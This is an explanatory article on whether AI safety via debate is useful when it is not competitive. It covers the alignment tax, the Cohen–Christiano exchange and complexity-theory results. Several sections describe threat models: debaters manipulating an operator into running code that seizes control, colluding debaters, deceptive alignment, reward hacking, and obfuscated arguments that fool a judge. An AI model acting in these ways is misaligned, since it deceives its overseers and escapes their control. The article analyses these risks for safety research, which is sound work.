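# Can AI safety via debate be useful if it is not competitive with other AI projects?

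## What debate is and what it means for it to be competitive

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training artificial intelligence (AI) systems to give honest answers to questions that people cannot check alone. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person or a weaker AI model acts as judge, and the system that persuades the judge earns the reward. The arguing and judging take time and money, and the answers may be worse than those of systems that other developers build without such a method. Whether debate would still be worth having then depends on whether weaker answers can help. If honest answers matter only when they come from a system as strong as anyone else's, researchers need to show that debate can produce such a system before much else about it matters. If weaker answers can still help, for example by exposing a flaw in a planned safety measure, a developer could gain from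 debate even if its systems were behind others or if using debate reduced its lead.

### The debate game

Developers commonly train an AI system by scoring what it does, and the scores are only as good as the scorer's understanding of the task. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed debate as a training method, ranks tasks by how hard they are to supervise. On the easiest, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. On others, such as making a robot do a backflip, nobody can demonstrate the behaviour but people recognise it when they see it. On harder tasks still, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to spot. A developer could train a second system to point out the flaws, but that system may also make mistakes, which something else would then have to point out. Debate repeats this process,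 with two systems attacking each other's claims until the dispute comes down to something a judge can settle. It is one of a family of methods, called scalable oversight, that aim to keep supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

The board game Go illustrates the intuition behind debate. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the game ends, when even a novice can count the score.

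In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and might be instructed to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely over many repetitions, trains each debater to win. The debaters are typically copies of one model playing against itself.

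*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of debate, built at Google DeepMind. Only the first debater proposes an answer, and the second criticises it. An AI judge votes eight times on each exchange, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes. If the first debater gets six votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

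Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there might side with him. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The judge would probably now prefer Alaska, but Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater concedes because they see nothing more they could say to change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of having heard enough is a poor signal to stop, since after Bob's first answer the judge may have forgotten about passports.

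This exchange leaves out a lot, such as the beaches of Bali and the summer temperatures of Alaska. All the points and counterpoints that bear on the question form a huge tree, and a debate follows one path through it. The path is informative only if both debaters choose their moves well, because a strong opponent would have steered the debate towards any weak point. For the same reason, Alice should still lose if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. People who argue to learn would find this rule odd, but it makes sense for a trained equilibrium in which each side already opens with its best case.

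All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not others. If it holds, they hope three other things are true. First, in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone), both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Second, ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium. Third, the debaters at that equilibrium are about as strong as AI trained with no safety measures.

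That last hope makes competitiveness part of the proposal from the start. The paper stresses that debate does not restrict how developers build the debaters, so that safe approaches can compete with unsafe ones. It also acknowledges that a model may need extra capacity to debate well, beyond what it needs to know the answer. Systems trained by debate would then be weaker than others, and developers would be less likely to use them. In response, it suggests that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think anyway, and that people may not want answers nobody can explain. It adds that if the strongest unexplained answers are too dangerous to use, developers would lose little by waiting for debate to catch up, provided the delay is acceptable. This partly answers whether uncompetitive debate can be useful, but the answer depends on how long the delay is and who else is willing to wait.

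### Debate in training and debate at the time of use

A developer can use debate to train a model, run a debate each time somebody asks a question, or do both. In the original proposal, debate is mainly a training game, and once training is over the developer can stop after the opening answers. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) also has the user of the finished product take the position that the first debater would have defended. The debater learned during training to choose positions expecting an able opponent, so the opponent no longer needs to be there.

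A developer can also run a debate at the time of use, where the user, or an AI judge acting for the user, reads the arguments and decides what to believe. This can be done with models that were never trained to debate, by instructing one copy to argue against another. Debate can succeed as a training method and fail at the time of use, or the reverse. Arguments between untrained debaters may do little for a judge even if thousands of rounds of training against an opponent would make a model more honest. A judge may also do well with today's untrained debaters but badly once training has taught them which of the judge's weaknesses to exploit.

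The developer pays for debate in training before anyone asks a question, whereas debate at the time of use makes every answer slower and more expensive.

### Two senses of "competitive"

A safety method is competitive with other projects if the AI it produces is about as capable and affordable as AI that others build without it. An overseer is competitive with the system it oversees if, with the help it gets, it understands enough to catch what that system is doing. Cohen (2020) drew this distinction in an exchange with Christiano in *the ai debate debate*, pointing out that an overseer can keep up with the system it supervises even if neither matches what other projects have. A laboratory might supervise a modest model very well while its rivals sell far stronger ones, or it might lead the market with a model whose arguments its own judges can no longer follow.

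Debate is an attempt to design oversight so that the overseer can match the system it oversees. The judge is weaker than the debaters but gets help from whichever debater is attacking the false claim. Because that debater is a copy of its opponent, it should be roughly able to find whatever its opponent is hiding. Irving and colleagues favor training both debaters from the same model partly because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. The arrangement depends on the judge being able to follow the attack, but not on what rival projects are building.

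Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, divided competitiveness with other projects into performance (how well a system does the relevant tasks), cost (how much it costs to build and run) and date (how soon it can exist). Which of these matters depends on how AI development unfolds. If the first system past some threshold of ability gained decisive power, a project that arrived 100 days after it would lose even if its system were twice as capable and half the price. If AI systems took over the economy gradually, over decades, the same delay would hardly matter.

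Two months later Hubinger proposed the distinction that is most useful for writing about debate. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing its whole lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the resulting system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A method might have only one of these, since it could be ruinously slow but produce an excellent system, or cost little but produce a poor one.

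Neither of Hubinger's tests requires a project to fully match its rivals. A method that delays a team's work by six months passes the training test if the team is twelve months ahead, but not if it is only one month ahead. The performance test depends on what people need done, so a system could be worse than the best one available and still be good enough for many jobs. Hubinger does insist that a proposal achieve something, since doing nothing is also safe, but one of the achievements he lists is being powerful enough to help with future research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their users intend. A system could plausibly do that even if it lost to its rivals in every commercial market. It therefore helps to define a useful answer separately, as one that lets its user do something they could not do as well without it. Carlsmith's definition of a solution in *What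 is it to solve the alignment problem?* allows for the same possibility, since it does not require keeping up with extremely incautious developers.

The evidence on whether debate passes Hubinger's training test is mixed. Self-play has worked well in Go and in video games such as StarCraft, which suggests that it could be an efficient way to train. But the rules of those games determine who wins, whereas debate as first conceived needs a human judge, and people are slow and expensive. A developer can train a model to predict human verdicts and let it judge most debates, although Hubinger warns that this may create new safety and cost problems. On performance, he points to theoretical results about very strong debaters before a limited judge, but notes that no real model is arbitrarily strong.

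### The alignment tax

What a developer gives up by using a safety method is usually called the alignment tax. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry defines it as the extra money, developer time and computing an aligned system requires, plus any performance it loses, relative to an unaligned alternative. The tax can range from zero, where there would be no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where aligning a system would make it useless. Debate presumably falls somewhere in between.

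Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's early language models, offers a way to put a number on lost performance. Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, asks how much extra computing the aligned model needs in order to match the unaligned one. Suppose an ordinary model answers 1,000 questions in 1,000 attempts. If the aligned model has to make two attempts at every question and keep the better one, it makes 2,000, and the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts on 100 of the questions and one on each of the rest, it makes 1,300, and the tax is 30 per cent. (Leike gives 40 per cent for this second case, which counts all four attempts as extra.)

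When the debate takes place determines when the extra computing is needed. Suppose each answer or statement takes one unit of computing. A debate at the time of use with two opening answers and four statements takes six units before the judge reads anything, which is at least 500 per cent more than a single answer. A model that was trained by debate and now simply answers takes one unit, because the extra computing was done during training. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, for instance, roughly half of each training batch goes to improving the critic and the other half to improving the answers.

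Converting performance into computing by taking the better of two attempts requires a way to tell which attempt is better, and people lack this on the questions for which they want debate. More computing may also fail to close the gap, however much is used. For such questions, the tax is real but can't be stated as a simple percentage.

Leike identifies two taxes besides the performance tax: the effort of developing the method, and the delay before a system is ready to deploy. How much of each a developer can accept depends on what the system is for. Among companies selling similar models, he thinks a performance tax of even 10 per cent might be prohibitive, because customers can switch so easily. For AI that does alignment research, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable. If that research would cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next system, a tax of 1,000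 per cent raises it to 11 per cent, which a developer could still pay. This calculation no longer holds if each generation's tax compounds with the last. Delay is a problem in either case, because safety work that finishes after the dangerous system is released is too late.

### What experiments compare debate with

Researchers can't practically run a rival AI project as a control group, so they compare debate with simpler setups, such as consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. The judge hears a capable advocate in both setups, so a difference in results indicates what the opposition adds.

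For training, the natural alternative to debate is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge assigns a reward to each answer. RLAIF is cheap and works on tasks without an answer key. Its weakness is reward hacking, where the model earns reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task, for example by flattering the user or boasting about its work. Kenton and colleagues consider this problem most pressing when the judge is weaker than the model it scores, which is the situation debate is meant for.

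Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a check against known correct answers. Experimenters use it as an approximate ceiling, to measure how far debate can close the gap between a fallible judge and an answer key. Nobody would choose debate where an answer key exists, so the questions in these experiments stand in for questions without known answers. Beating reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) does not make debate competitive with other projects, because they can combine answer keys, human ratings and any other methods that work.

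## The argument over whether an uncompetitive debate can be safe or useful

In 2020 Michael Cohen, who had proposed ways of confining AI systems, posted a concern about debate on an AI safety forum. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate paper, replied. Their exchange, *the ai debate debate*, began with the danger a debater might pose to the people running it, but soon turned to whether debate can be safe at all if the AI it produces is weaker than the alternatives.

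### How a debater could win by taking control

A debater is rewarded when the verdict goes its way, and persuading the judge is only one way to get that verdict. Cohen worries that a debater could trick the operator, the person reading its messages, into running a program that would seize power over the world, remove the operator and declare that debater the winner. A debater could do this without being hostile to people, as long as it was able to find the plan and counted the resulting reward as a gain.

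Cohen judges how serious this is by considering a single, extremely capable chatbot with no opponent. Its actions are dictionary words and digits, which appear one at a time on a screen. Its observations are whatever the operator types back, including an empty line when the operator presses "enter" to see the next word. An agent with horizon N chooses each word to maximise some function of its next N observations, so a horizon-1 agent considers only the next one.

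Cohen is fairly sure that a horizon-1 agent would never construct a catastrophic argument, because nothing after the operator's next keystroke matters to it. Such an agent would also be useless, since it could not plan a sentence. He thinks an agent with a horizon of a million would very likely take over the world to control what it observes, and he does not rule this out at a horizon of a thousand. These are intuitions, and he says he got the figure of a thousand from the length of rebuttals in peer review.

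One commenter doubted that even horizon 1 is safe. The programmers might go on holiday for a month before typing their next reply, giving the agent time to influence that reply. If the chance of a holiday is 1 in 1,000, the agent maximises W = (999/1000)U + (1/1000)V, where U is its reward if the programmers stay and V its reward if they leave. A message slightly worse than the best on U could then score highest on W if it also set up a second AI to type the agent's preferred reply during a holiday. Cohen answers that his agent can print only one word before each observation and cannot choose which programs to run. This answers the objection for the one-word agent, but the commenter meant an agent that can print as much text as it likes. A horizon counts observations, so a developer relying on a short one must also limit how much the agent can say between observations and how long it may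 have to wait for them.

Debate therefore becomes useful at some horizon above 1, N_useful, and dangerous at another, N_dangerous. Cohen suggests starting with a small N and raising it slowly until the system starts to do useful work, which he calls the tiptoe approach. If N_useful is lower than N_dangerous, the developer stops in time without learning where the danger begins. If N_dangerous is lower, the system becomes dangerous before it becomes useful.

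Cohen warns that both thresholds may vary wildly with the topic, and that a debate about how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AI could be particularly risky. People would also badly want help with that topic. The tiptoe approach also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, because stopping at the shortest useful horizon gives up whatever a longer one would add, while other projects can build agents that plan much further ahead.

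### Whether the opponent prevents it

In debate, a second AI system has a strong incentive to stop the first from winning. Cohen does not find this very reassuring, because the second system would also gain from a takeover. He compares the debaters to two equally matched basketball players shooting from opposite ends of the three-point line, each trying to score first, where scoring represents taking over the world. The hope is that their shots collide above the hoop and bounce away. Cohen thinks that if both keep trying, one of them is more likely than not to score, provided the shot is not too hard. Even if collisions stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be about 63 per cent.

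But neither player in this analogy guards the hoop, whereas a debater could warn the operator not to run its opponent's code. That might be far easier than organising a takeover of its own, and the debater has a reason to do it as long as one debater's gain is the other's loss. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020), a follow-up to Cohen's post, shows how easily a well-meant change to the rules could remove that reason. Suppose that pointing out a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5 per cent but carry a 10 per cent chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but it does better to keep quiet if confusion means that both debaters lose.

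Debaters trained on strictly opposed rewards may still not have strictly opposed goals. A commenter on the follow-up post points out that training could teach each debater to pursue a different proxy for winning. One might maximise the amount of human DNA near the button that records the verdict, while the other tries to keep electricity from flowing through the button's wire. Both could succeed by working together to unplug the button and ram it into the human. The post's author answers that developers would have to solve this problem for a single AI too, and so treats it as separate from debate. The commenter adds that even debaters with exactly opposite goals could cooperate if they disagreed about the facts, since each might expect the same event to favour it. The author replies that making the debaters copies of one model would remove most such disagreements, but concedes that some manipulations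 of a judge may still be easier to carry out than to prevent. How much the opponent protects the judge therefore depends on how often a warning is enough to stop a manipulation, and the basketball analogy relies on an assumption about how often that is.

Cohen's preferred solution removes the incentive for a takeover. He would put the moderator, the person overseeing the debate, inside a sealed box and end the debate when the moderator leaves. A debater would gain nothing by persuading the moderator to go out and run its code, because the debate would end before the code ran. The usual proposal to put an AI in a box has a major weakness, since the person reading its messages can carry them anywhere. In Cohen's design, the messages can't leave the box until the reward no longer depends on what happens outside, so nobody would have to search for a safe N.

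The box does not ensure that the winning answer is true, and people may act on that answer after the moderator leaves the box. The box also protects people only if the debaters care about nothing beyond the debate. Cohen assumes what his agents maximise, but a developer using machine learning chooses only what to reward. It is an open question how far systems trained on short-term rewards acquire longer-term goals.

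Cohen's argument, including points that he made later in the exchange, can be set out in six steps:

1. Seizing control of how the debate is decided would win it.
2. A capable debater with a long enough horizon would find a way to get the operator to help it do so.
3. An opponent with the same incentive does not reliably prevent this.
4. A short horizon, or a box around the moderator, can remove the incentive.
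5. Once the incentive is gone, a judge who cannot follow the arguments gets bad answers but does not cause a catastrophe.
6. A developer can therefore run debate safely without matching other projects, and can find out by trying whether its answers are any use.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano objects mainly to the fifth step. He thinks safety comes from the quality of the answers, because people would use honest answers to catch an AI that is working against them. If a malicious agent understands much more than the answers convey, it can do harm that the answers do not reveal. The person overseeing it is then hardly better off than someone supervising a much smarter AI without help.

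The problem could begin during training, because a debater learns from the judge's verdicts, which are accurate only if somebody points out what the judge has missed. Christiano describes debate as using aligned agents to guide the training of another. If those agents cannot follow what the trained agent is doing, some of its harmful behaviour will earn reward and so become more common. He concludes that training will "at least in the limit" produce an agent that kills its overseers.

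Christiano is thinking of deceptive alignment, a failure in which an AI behaves well under supervision because doing so serves some other goal. Every plausible way he sees of preventing it requires an aligned overseer who can understand what a treacherous agent is doing. A developer could instead try to keep misaligned agents from ever arising inside the system, but he thinks that is much harder than making sure they have no advantage when they do.

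Christiano's steps are as follows:

1. Debate is meant to produce honest answers with which people can detect and stop a malicious agent.
2. The answers can do this only if they reflect about as much understanding as that agent has.
3. Without such answers, a person is back to supervising a smarter AI directly.
4. Debate relies on aligned agents to guide training, and if they are too weak, training converges on a dangerous agent.
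5. Debate is therefore unlikely to be safe without being approximately competitive, even if only one AI project exists.
6. Where there are other projects, an AI that could easily kill its developer to win a debate would probably come too late, because somebody else's AI would already have killed the developer for money.

Because of the last step, Christiano doubts that safety without competitiveness matters much in practice, except in worlds where one project has a very large lead or AI advances very quickly.

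### Cohen's objections and Christiano's answers

Cohen first objects to the use of the word "safe", which he wants to keep for an AI that is not trying to kill anyone. He wants a different word for an AI that can also protect people from other agents. A pocket calculator, for example, is safe in the first sense but can't protect anyone. Cohen accepts that debate will not help stop malicious AI if it produces no useful answers, but he denies that this makes debate itself dangerous.

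Christiano answers that he meant the narrow sense too. He knows of no debate-like process that could produce an AI that is not trying to kill people unless the process is competitive, because weak overseers would let training go wrong. Cohen takes this to be about debaters with long horizons, whom he would not trust even if they were evenly matched. To keep people safe, Cohen wants the AI to have nothing to gain from a takeover, while Christiano wants someone who would notice one coming.

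Cohen proposes separating "ambitious" AI, which tries to take over the world, from "deceitful" AI, which misleads the moderator. This distinction between two kinds of safety is sound. An overseer's ignorance leaves room for deceit, but it leads to ambition only if the agent also considers what it could gain outside the debate. Christiano's claim about training is a prediction. It could fail because real training stops well short of the limit, or because an agent that exploits a judge's mistakes may never find a takeover worth attempting.

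Cohen then points out that an overseer has to keep up only with its own system, not with other projects. Christiano grants this but asks how a developer would make sure the overseer keeps up. If the system is too strong for its overseer, the developer has to hold it back, and Christiano says it is "not clear how this is going to work and be stable". The only appealing option he sees is to make the overseer strong enough.

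He does not explain the instability. One possible cause is that the developer would have to know how capable the system is to decide how far to hold it back, and a deceptive system might conceal this. Every improvement to the system would also bring the problem back. Cohen's point still holds logically, though, and it limits what the example of a single project can prove. Such a project has no rivals to keep up with, so the only competitiveness it could need is between its overseer and its own system.

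The two kinds of competitiveness are still connected by the question of whether a developer has to hold its system back. If the developer can strengthen the overseer to match whatever ordinary training produces, the resulting system should be about as good as anyone's, apart from the cost of the oversight. If the developer has to weaken the system instead, it falls behind. Christiano's doubts about holding systems back are therefore why the need for good oversight becomes a need to keep up with other projects.

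Cohen also objects that Christiano's remark about somebody else's AI having already killed the developer proves too much. If dangerous agents always reach a given level of ingenuity before safe ones, there is little hope for any safety research as AI improves, since the point of the research is to use that ingenuity safely. Christiano restates the claim more carefully, saying that people who cannot protect themselves from an AI in their own laboratory, under conditions they control, probably cannot protect themselves from AI in the outside world.

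Cohen replies that the AI in his example was not under careful control, since its horizon had no limit. Without contradiction, a project could be able to survive its own AI only if it is careful, while no rival yet has anything comparable. To rule this out, Christiano must also assume that dangerous systems appear elsewhere at about the same time, and he and Cohen made opposite predictions about that.

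Cohen's last objection is that other designs might avoid treachery without an overseer who could recognise it. He asks whether Christiano thinks the only plausible approach to alignment is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with copies of an AI to supervise the training of a better one. Christiano says no, but asks what, apart from avoiding machine learning altogether, would prevent deceptive alignment without competitiveness.

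Cohen proposes an AI that shows an operator messages to help with randomly chosen prediction tasks. The operator predicts after seeing the message, but the prediction is scored against what would have happened if the message had never appeared. So if the task is to predict tomorrow's share price, the AI could not improve its score by writing something that moves the price, only by helping the operator predict better. Cohen also mentions penalising an AI for its impact on the world and making it conservative in its choices. These methods might allow agents that do more than show people text, but he thinks such agents would be much harder to make safe.

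Removing one way for an AI to benefit from manipulation does not determine what goals training will produce, so the prediction scheme falls well short of showing that treachery can be avoided. But Christiano's claim covered every plausible approach, so Cohen needs only one exception. Because Cohen's example isn't a debate, it supports the idea that some uncompetitive AI could be safe but doesn't address Christiano's account of how debate goes wrong.

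### The four combinations

Debate can have both kinds of competitiveness or only one. Neither author laid out the cases this way, and some entries below are inferences from what they wrote.

| | Competitive with other projects | Not competitive with other projects |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer competitive with the overseen system** | Cohen: useful, and safe if the debaters have nothing to gain from a takeover. Christiano: the case debate is meant to achieve, since honest answers can expose malicious agents inside the project and help defend against those outside. | Cohen: can be safe, and can be useful while no rival has a dangerous system. Christiano: training might be safe if the balance lasts, but holding the system back may not be stable, and other projects' AI may decide what happens. |
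| **Overseer not competitive with the overseen system** | Cohen: dangerous with long horizons, but a short horizon, a box or another design might make it safe despite unreliable answers. Christiano: unsafe, because training favours harmful behaviour that the overseer cannot see. | Cohen: can be safe under the same conditions, but may be of little use. Christiano: unsafe if training goes far enough, and unable to protect anyone from stronger AI elsewhere. |

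The authors disagree most in the bottom row, where an overseer cannot follow its own system. They disagree there about what training produces and whether a developer can reliably remove the incentive for a takeover, so their disagreement would remain even if every other AI project closed. In the top right, they could agree about everything inside the laboratory and still disagree about the value of the result, because that depends on what other projects have built and when.

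A developer that holds its system back until the overseer can follow it moves from the bottom left of the table to the top right. Cohen could regard this as a reasonable use of a lead over other projects, but in Christiano's view it trades one danger for another unless the lead is large.

### Why Christiano wants parity with other projects

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) had already described a future in which a persistent disadvantage would matter a great deal. He considers how people might keep control of the long-run future if some AI systems do not share their aims. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence, such as money, which is useful for many different goals.

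Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control 99 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and a strategy as good as the AI's. By symmetry, every group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people together should keep about 99 per cent of the influence. The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a game theory argument about games where an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

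The symmetry fails if the unaligned AI is better at thinking. People therefore need aligned AI of about the same quality, and a large alignment tax would leave them unable to copy some of the unaligned AI's strategies. How much this matters depends on whether the disadvantage grows. If people lost a tenth of their resources once, they would still have about 89 times as much as the unaligned AI. If instead the AI doubled its resources in every period while people's resources grew by only 80 per cent, people's share would still be about 97 per cent after ten periods, but the AI would overtake them after 44. People could tolerate a temporary disadvantage, but would eventually lose control if even a smaller one persisted.

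Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, sees a tension between competing well and remaining under human control. He argues that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals without such restraint, and that the user may mistakenly fail to understand the strategies that people need to copy. Christiano replies that the user's wishes can be much broader than a particular plan. An instruction such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" would leave the AI to work out the strategy. This helps only if the user has grounds to trust a strategy they cannot understand, and Christiano relies on honest answers to provide those grounds.

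Wei Dai also observes that trying to match unaligned AI is only one plan among several. If it proves too difficult, people might try to gain enough of an advantage to prevent unaligned AI from arising, or persuade governments to coordinate. Debate could help either effort even if the AI it produced were weaker than the unaligned systems they aim to prevent. Matching unaligned AI is also not always enough. If a small group can destroy a much larger one in a surprise attack, the larger group gains little from being able to use the same strategy afterwards. The strategy-stealing assumption gives a good reason to want competitive AI in a long contest for resources, but it does not show that an uncompetitive debate would be useless before or outside such a contest.

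### Debate as a source of competitiveness

Cohen and Christiano argue about what follows if debate makes AI weaker, but Richard Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, suggests that debate could make systems more competitive. This is plausible because training on a judge's scores stops helping once the judge can no longer tell better answers from worse ones. If an opponent's criticisms let the judge assess harder answers, the model can keep improving, and developers would have a commercial reason to use debate. Only experiments can show whether the gain is worth the extra resources debate requires.

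Ngo thinks that systems which only answer questions could be useful without being competitive, that even a small lead would help, and that partial success could be enough. His view is closer to Cohen's on this point, but he relies on debate improving human judgement, while Cohen left open whether it would.

In the comments under Ngo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, raises a problem that a short horizon would not solve. He imagines an AI that looks no further ahead than the next human rating and cannot seize control of the rating button. It still searches for sentences that people rate highly, and some of those will exploit weaknesses in human judgement.

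Yudkowsky illustrates this with a simple model in which a rating U is the sum of an answer's real value V and an error D. Suppose V and D are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 10. An answer rated 11 then has an expected value of only 1, and the other 10 points are error. If debate reduced the variance of the errors to 1, an answer with the same rating would have an expected value of 5.5. Real errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread. A stronger search covers more possible answers and is more likely to reach those where human judgement is worst, so Yudkowsky expects a hard enough search to make the judge fail in ways nobody can foresee.

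Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky's argument and counts it as a reason in favor of debate. He hopes debate will raise the maximum complexity of the arguments people can reliably evaluate. He accepts that debate will fail at some point, but hopes people will first have used it to find an alignment method that works for stronger systems.

Another commenter doubts that the comparison with Go supports even this much. The rules of Go are fixed, and no move can rearrange the board so that the opponent has no reply, but an argument might influence a human judge so that the other debater has no effective reply. The commenter suspects that the real work of alignment would be fixing the judge's weaknesses, and that debate would only search for answers people approve of.

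Ngo would want to use debate to compare candidate training processes or whole approaches to AI research. He expects that many techniques would produce safe AI and that the hard part is finding them. For this purpose, debate's answers must be reliable on questions about as hard as that research, but they need not match those of the best AI available. He has no strong intuition about whether debate would stay reliable up to that point.

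## What theory says an honest answer costs

Ngo's hope depends on how hard a question can get before debate stops giving reliable answers. Computer scientists have studied a simplified form of this problem, in which a limited algorithm replaces the human judge. For a developer worried about falling behind, the most important part of their work is about how much computing an honest debater needs to beat a liar. If the honest debater can win with about as much computing as the liar uses, debate could reward honesty without requiring much more computing. If refuting a lie takes much more computing than telling it, the developer must pay for the extra computing, avoid many questions, or accept that training will sometimes reward lying.

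### What debate could settle with unlimited computing

Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If an algorithm takes n² steps on a question of n symbols, doubling the question's length quadruples the number of steps. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps needs twice as many for every extra symbol and soon becomes impractical to run.

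Theorists sort problems into complexity classes by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI supplies an answer and evidence the judge can check, the judge can answer the questions in NP, which includes large Sudoku-like puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. Letting a second AI reply to the evidence extends the range of questions the judge can answer, and further rounds extend it again. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players lets the judge answer the questions in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

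Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds a single number remains, and the judge can quickly test whether it is prime. If Alice gave the true total at the start, Bob has no false count to point to.

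The theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing, so it doesn't show how much computing an honest answer takes. In this example Alice can lie by making up two numbers. Bob can't tell which half contains the lie without counting primes himself, and the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite would take him roughly 10^15 steps. They describe their complexity results as analogies only, and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve, and that the limit could instead be the debaters' capacity and training, which a developer has to pay for.

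### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which people acted as both debaters and judges, using physics questions such as one about icebergs. At first, dishonest debaters could get by on evasion and ambiguity, so the researchers changed the rules. One new rule, cross-examination, was designed with AI debaters in mind. It lets a debater ask a saved copy of its opponent what an earlier statement meant. The copy was saved before the debate continued, so it cannot tailor its answer to what came later.

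The new rules did not stop dishonest debaters from building long arguments that contained a fatal error nobody could easily find. Barnes and Christiano describe how to build these obfuscated arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this many times. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

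RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored, illustrates the problem. A quick test shows that it has prime factors but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater could say that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but if it could say which, it could factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since the honest debater could tell the judge that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. The physics arguments were harder to expose. Honest arguments about the same questions were also long and depended on many steps, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to reach the right verdict.

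Suppose a false conclusion depends on 1,000 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, and the dishonest debater wins whenever the judge misses it. Checking 100 different subclaims raises the chance to 10 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes 950 checks, which is nearly the whole argument. If each subclaim rests on 1,000 more, and only one of those million is false, a single random check at the bottom level has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

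The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument with 1,000 true subclaims looks almost the same. Any step the judge checks is true in the honest case and almost always true in the dishonest one. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound, and the other says it has a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search or if many of its parts would have to be wrong before the conclusion failed. In terms of complexity theory, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can establish from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the class of problems with proofs short enough to write down and check with the help of random sampling.

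They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Experts are often right to be 90 per cent confident in something they could not justify to a layperson step by step, because they rely on concepts and instincts from experience. An AI trained without debate can use such instincts whenever they are good. Debate rewards them only if the debater can defend them, so a system trained with debate might give worse answers even if debating required no extra resources.

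### Writing out the whole argument

One way to deal with hidden flaws is to make Alice write out every step of her argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) assumes that the full argument has polynomial length and that a person with enough time could check the answer by reading it. Bob predicts how a person would judge each step and names one he thinks is wrong. The judge looks only at that step. If a person could check each of the 1,000 subclaims directly, Bob would go through them all and name the false one, and the judge would make one decision.

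The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the length of the argument. More computing power can't make a false step true, so the honest debater wins even if the liar's computing power is unlimited.

People do not always agree, so another version of the protocol has Alice estimate how likely a person is to accept each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a three in four chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this estimate, the judge asks a number of people and checks whether about three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

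The number of people needed does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. It grows with the square of K, which measures how far a small shift in individual judgements can move the final answer. With K equal to 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgements on a disputed step. The computer-checked proof uses different constants, and a practical version would probably need far fewer judgements, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a small number.

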